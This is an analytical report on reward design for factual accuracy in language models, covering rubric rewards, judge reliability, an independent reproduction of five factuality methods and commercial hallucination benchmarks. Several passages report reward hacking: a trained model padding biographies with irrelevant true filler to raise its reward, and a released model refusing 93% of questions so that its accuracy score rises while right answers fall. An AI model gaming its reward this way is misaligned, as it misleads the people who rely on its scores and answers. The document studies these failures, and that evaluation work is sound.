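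$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r}{R} & \text{if any required point is missing,}\\[6pt] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o}{O} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rubric for a biography of Marie Curie might require her two Nobel Prizes and her discovery of polonium and radium, with her birthplace and wartime work as optional points. A biography with all the required points and one optional point would score 0.9. An accurate paragraph about her favourite composer would not raise the score.

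The combined reward is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W. G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests and two judges. The last column is the share of creative-writing comparisons the model won against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing |
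|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question called for. The detail term brought back factual sentences but not the important points, and coverage stayed below its original level. Only the versions with a rubric raised coverage. In a second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the same reward for support, rubric and relevance raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and improved all the other measures except the number of factual sentences.

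These averages probably understate the rubric's benefit. In one of the four tests, the model writes biographies from memory, and Qwen's coverage there fell from 0.39 to between 0.04 and 0.05 under every reward, including those that raised coverage elsewhere. The drop is so uniform that it looks more like a difference in how the original model was tested than an effect of training. Excluding that test, the combined reward raised coverage from 0.48 to 0.65 and the share of fully supported answers from 25% to 36%.

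The rubric therefore discourages both empty answers and true but irrelevant statements. It is less effective against false claims, because the support term is all-or-nothing. An answer that covers every point and wins the comparison earns 0.5 whether it contains one unsupported sentence or twenty. A model that is going to make at least one mistake anyway is therefore not penalised for adding doubtful sentences that might cover another point.

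The models that write the rubrics can also make mistakes. If GPT-5.4 listed Curie's 1911 prize as the prize in Medicine, the coverage term would reward answers that repeat the error. This risk is greatest for questions without a source document, because neither the rubric writer nor the judge has a text to check the facts against.

### A second judge

Many researchers train against one checker and evaluate with another, which can show how much of the gain depends on mistakes that only the first checker makes. Tamo and colleagues, for example, measured a much smaller drop in hallucination rates when they evaluated with a second entailment classifier.

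Wang and colleagues used two judges to evaluate answers from the same models, and their separate results show how much the measured improvement can depend on the judge. On a test that asks for biographies based on a Wikipedia article, the combined rubric reward raised Qwen's share of fully supported answers from 17.4% to 20.7% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and from 11.9% to 37.9% with GPT-OSS-120B. Wang and colleagues don't name the judge they used in training, so it's unclear whether either evaluation was independent of the reward.

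Training could use a second judge and reward the model only for claims that both judges accept. But both may accept the same false claim, because they have probably learned from much of the same text. Even if the second judge made its mistakes independently, with the same acceptance rates as the first, hard-to-check errors would still make up 15% of the trained model's claims in the example at the start. If the second judge had better evidence and accepted only half of those errors, their share would fall to about 10%.

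## Do the reported gains hold up under independent measurement?

Nearly all the results so far come from tests in which the method's designers also chose the model, the questions and the judge. In October 2026, Pratuat Amatya and three colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which they describe as the first independent reproduction of five such methods. Outsiders can't repeat the training of commercial chatbots, so the evidence on those consists of public benchmarks and the developers' own figures.

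### Rebuilding five methods

Four of the five methods appeared earlier: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and Xilun Chen and colleagues' claim-counting reward, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The fifth, FAITH (Dong and others, 2026), samples several answers to each training question, uses their agreement to estimate whether the model has learned the fact, and adds this estimate to the prompt. PPO then trains the model with a reward from −2 to +2 that depends on the estimate, and a final stage corrects the answers using retrieved text.

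Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as far as the released code and data allowed. They wrote to all five groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released material, but only the FAITH group had replied by publication.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary DPO training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
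| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Right answers among SimpleQA questions attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on fact-seeking requests | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH, without the retrieval stage | Change in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In Amatya and colleagues' replication, FLAME scored higher than in the original paper, but so did the ordinary fine-tuned model it should improve on, at 53.9. FLAME led that model by 0.3 points, compared with 3.2 in the original paper. It led ordinary DPO by 2.6 points, mainly because ordinary DPO had made the model less accurate. The original paper also claimed that factual training does not reduce helpfulness, but in the replication a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the DPO model's only 37.7% of the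 time. Amatya and colleagues had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and its retired judge, which may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, making 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, which raised F1 by 2.7 points. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with the method, F1 fell. They had left out the general-purpose preference data that FactAlign mixes with its factual labels, and the original paper also reported a slight decline without those data. The published gain therefore seems to depend on both the preference data and the factual labels.

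KnowRL's score reproduced, but it counts only the questions a model doesn't refuse. The starting model refused 10% of 500 SimpleQA questions and got 9 of the other 449 right, or 2.0%. The released KnowRL model refused 93% and got 2 of the other 35 right, or 5.7%. The score almost tripled even though right answers fell from nine to two. Wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33, because the trained model refused so many more questions. In Ren and colleagues' results, the trained model refused only 41% of the time, so the released model may come from a different training run.

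Reinforcement learning played a small role in FAITH's gains even in the published results. The full system improved precision by about ten points on average, but by only 1.2 without the retrieval stage, so most of the gain came from looking up information. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the system without that stage because its data and one of its configuration files were unavailable at the time. Their model almost never refused a question, although 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test, were unknown according to FAITH's own estimate.

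### One model and four tests

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and gave the resulting models the same tests. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore checked the claims in 495 biographies and in answers to the 253 fact-seeking requests in Alpaca-Fact. Percentages for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are shares of all questions.

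| Training | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% |
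| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% |

None of the trained models was significantly better than the untrained one on these standard scores. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model.

Amatya and colleagues found one other significant gain, after removing claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. FactGRPO's F1 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. They used the same F1 measure as Luo and colleagues, with K, the expected number of supported claims, set at 20. The gain was no longer significant with K at 23, the median after they added another run to the comparison.

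The FactGRPO model also declined fewer short questions. It declined 41% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 81% for the untrained Llama, so the share of wrong answers more than tripled. Supervised training caused this change, since the share of declined questions had already fallen to 42% before reinforcement learning began. FAITH's biographies had likewise shrunk to three words before PPO began.

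With every method, the final stage changed accuracy on the short tests by at most 0.7 percentage points and precision on the long ones by less than three, with no significant differences. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between on-policy and offline training matters little. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the on-policy stages were short and had little chance to change the model. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained for much longer and found a modest advantage for online training.

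### Rewards for format, brevity and filler

A reward that captures what its method is meant to teach should be higher for the trained model's answers than for the untrained model's. Amatya and colleagues used each method's reward to score long-form answers from every model except FAITH's, and for KnowRL's reward they also scored short answers. FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward was higher for its own model's answers, but only because the other models' answers lacked the required format and automatically received −1. Only FactAlign's reward gave its own model higher scores for a reason other than formatting, and the difference was small.

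KnowRL's reward had almost nothing to measure on open-ended prompts. The model didn't write the tags that the formatting reward checks for, and the factual reward finds Wikipedia pages by title, which ordinary questions don't supply. FAITH's reward counts an answer as correct if the reference answer contains it, so a fragment can pass. The FAITH model had also learned from short reference answers, which more directly explains its one-word replies.

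Irrelevant true statements, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims, raise FactGRPO's reward. When prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it might not have any information about him, then wrote that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and named some famous ones. The precision term of the reward for this answer was 0.93. Another answer, to a prompt about Rangi Te Kanawa, moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

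These answers came from a training run whose reward lacked the relevance term, and they resemble the essay on immigration law that Xilun Chen and colleagues found in their early experiments. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with that term, the scores hardly changed. The term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

It is less clear whether training increased the filler. Amatya and colleagues found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and treat this as reward hacking. But that is the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that answer at length. The reward does credit filler, and a model trained for longer might exploit that more, but this one doesn't appear to have done so.

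### How far the scores can be trusted

The choice of scoring method affected the scores more than most of the training did. The table shows how the untrained model's scores changed when Amatya and colleagues scored essentially the same answers differently.

| Change in scoring | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Count only relevant claims | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 61.8% | 49.1% |
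| Check claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision, biographies | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1, biographies | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as judge | Right answers, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 46.6% |

Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, and the choice of source also changed how the models ranked. FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's when checked against Wikipedia, but slightly lower when checked against web search. Repeated measurements also varied. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims both times from fewer than half of them.

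To check VeriScore's verdicts, two authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

If those rates held for every claim, a measured precision of P would correspond to a true share of supported claims of

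$$0.97\,P + 0.35\,(1-P) = 0.35 + 0.62\,P.$$

The untrained model's 35% would then really be about 57%, and a measured gain of 20 points would be a real gain of about 12. This correction is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and because training against VeriScore could change its error rates by favouring false claims that it accepts. The audit also suggests that a reward built on VeriScore penalises many supported claims, since about a third of the claims VeriScore rejected had support.

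The relevance filter had a similar bias. The two authors agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant, so the measured drop in precision after filtering is probably too large.

### The case for the original papers

One fair objection is that nobody ran these methods at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and write that their result bounds only what the method can achieve with that much training. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first block of steps to 0.718 in the last, so the run can't show whether a higher reward would make answers more accurate.

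For the common test they also trained small adapters (added sets of weights) and left the rest of the model fixed. They ran each method only once, so the variation across random seeds is unknown. The test also omitted one of FLAME's main ideas, which is to train a model on its own answers. Here Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers by the much larger Llama-2-70B.

The tests were, however, sensitive enough to detect a large effect. A difference of 0.017 in F1 counted as significant, so a gain of 20 points in precision, like the one Xilun Chen and colleagues published, would have been obvious. These versions of the methods produced nothing of that size. A developer who tried one of them on a modest budget should expect a similar result, but it is still unknown whether the full training would work.

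Tong Chen and colleagues' binary reward was not among the five. Luo and colleagues tested it and found little gain in precision. They used it only as a baseline for their own method, so there is still no careful reproduction at full scale.

### Recall in commercial models

Commercial developers can afford far longer training. The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests what their models can recall. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. As in the first version, the hallucination rate is calculated as a share of the questions the model didn't get right. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

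At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, with 68%. The remaining figures follow from the definitions. If a is the share of right answers, h the hallucination rate and n the net score as a fraction, then

$$n = a - h\,(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{n+h}{1+h}.$$

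For Gemini 4 Carbon, n is 0.54 and h is 0.11, so a is about 0.59. All shares in the table except the hallucination rate are out of all questions, and rounding affects the totals.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

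Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave almost five times as many wrong answers. Someone who will check every answer might prefer it, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be better for someone who can't.

Press reports often omit these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis reported a lower rate, 4%, for its sibling Gemini 4 Argon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gave a figure for Carbon without stating the reasoning setting or the denominator, and wrote that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* applies the same figure only to questions for which the model didn't have the answer.

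A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. In June 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right. In April, the most knowledgeable model on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 57% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 86%, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions.

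Models have made progress since Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in November 2025, when only three leading models had a net score above zero. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test doesn't explain the rise to 54. There is also little sign that models had memorised published questions, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

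Some of the improvement probably comes from models declining to answer more often, and developers now have a reason to train for that. Accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This weighting is a step toward what Kalai and colleagues wanted, which was for leading benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses.

### Long conversations with citations

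AA-Omniscience uses short questions, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers over several turns of conversation. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model then asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

A judge model looks up each cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one tested claim cited the SimpleQA paper as covering time-sensitive knowledge, but SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers don't change over time. The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of claims checked, up to five per answer. For programming, it is the number of whole answers, because an isolated line of code is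 hard to verify.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination, so these rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. The judge is fairly reliable. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Both models have since had successors, so the figures are more useful for showing what makes errors common than for estimating current error rates.

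Search reduced invented sources proportionally more than misreported ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share that the source didn't support fell from 74% to 52%. Many of the papers were PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

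The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on the test. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, OpenAI reports a rate between 1% and 2% for its GPT-5 reasoning model on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions about well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues measured 64.8% for the same model on HalluHard, also without search. LongFact doesn't require citations, and HalluHard deliberately asks about details that few web pages mention.

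### What developers report

Developers mostly publish relative reductions on their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT that produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. OpenAI measured both reductions internally and gave no absolute rates, so the 52.5% reduction could be a drop from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

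"Fewer hallucinated claims" may also refer to a count rather than a rate. OpenAI writes in the same announcement that the new model's answers are tighter and less verbose. If they contained 30% fewer claims, for instance, a 52.5% drop in the number of false claims would be only a 32% drop in the share of claims that were false.

According to bb.lv, OpenAI reported that in conversations that users had flagged, the larger GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often than its predecessor's, but factual errors in its responses fell by only 3%. Longer answers could explain the difference. For example, a model that makes 10 claims, 60% of them correct, makes four errors. If it makes 15 claims and 74% are correct, it makes about 3.9. OpenAI also cautioned that these conversations don't represent ordinary use.

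### Why one training method can't take the credit

Even if these reductions are accurate, a factual reward may have contributed little to them, because several other changes have effects of similar size. The table uses figures from Fan and colleagues, except for the last row, which compares OpenAI's chart for models without browsing with its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| What changed | Model and test | Hallucination rate | Relative reduction |
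|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Claude Opus 4.5, HalluHard average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 50% |
| Reasoning, from none to high | GPT-5.2, legal questions | 46.4% → 25.7% | 45% |
| Size | GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, HalluHard average | 85.1% → 71.8% | 16% |
| Newer version | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, HalluHard average | 71.8% → 58.8% | 18% |
| Web browsing | GPT-5 with reasoning, biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 73% |

Turning on search halved Claude Opus 4.5's error rate without any retraining, which is about the same as the 52.5% improvement OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also says the new model is better at deciding when to search, so some or even most of its improvement could come from searching more often. The announcement doesn't describe the training, so a reward for accurate claims could have contributed the rest, or nothing.

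The row for newer versions has the same problem. GPT-5.2 may differ from GPT-5 in its training text, its size and how readily it abstains, as well as in any rewards. To isolate the effect of a reward, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward, compare them with the same access to search, and report how many claims each makes and how often each declines to answer. The academic papers come closer to this, but they use small models, and the choice of judge can change the scores by more than the training does.
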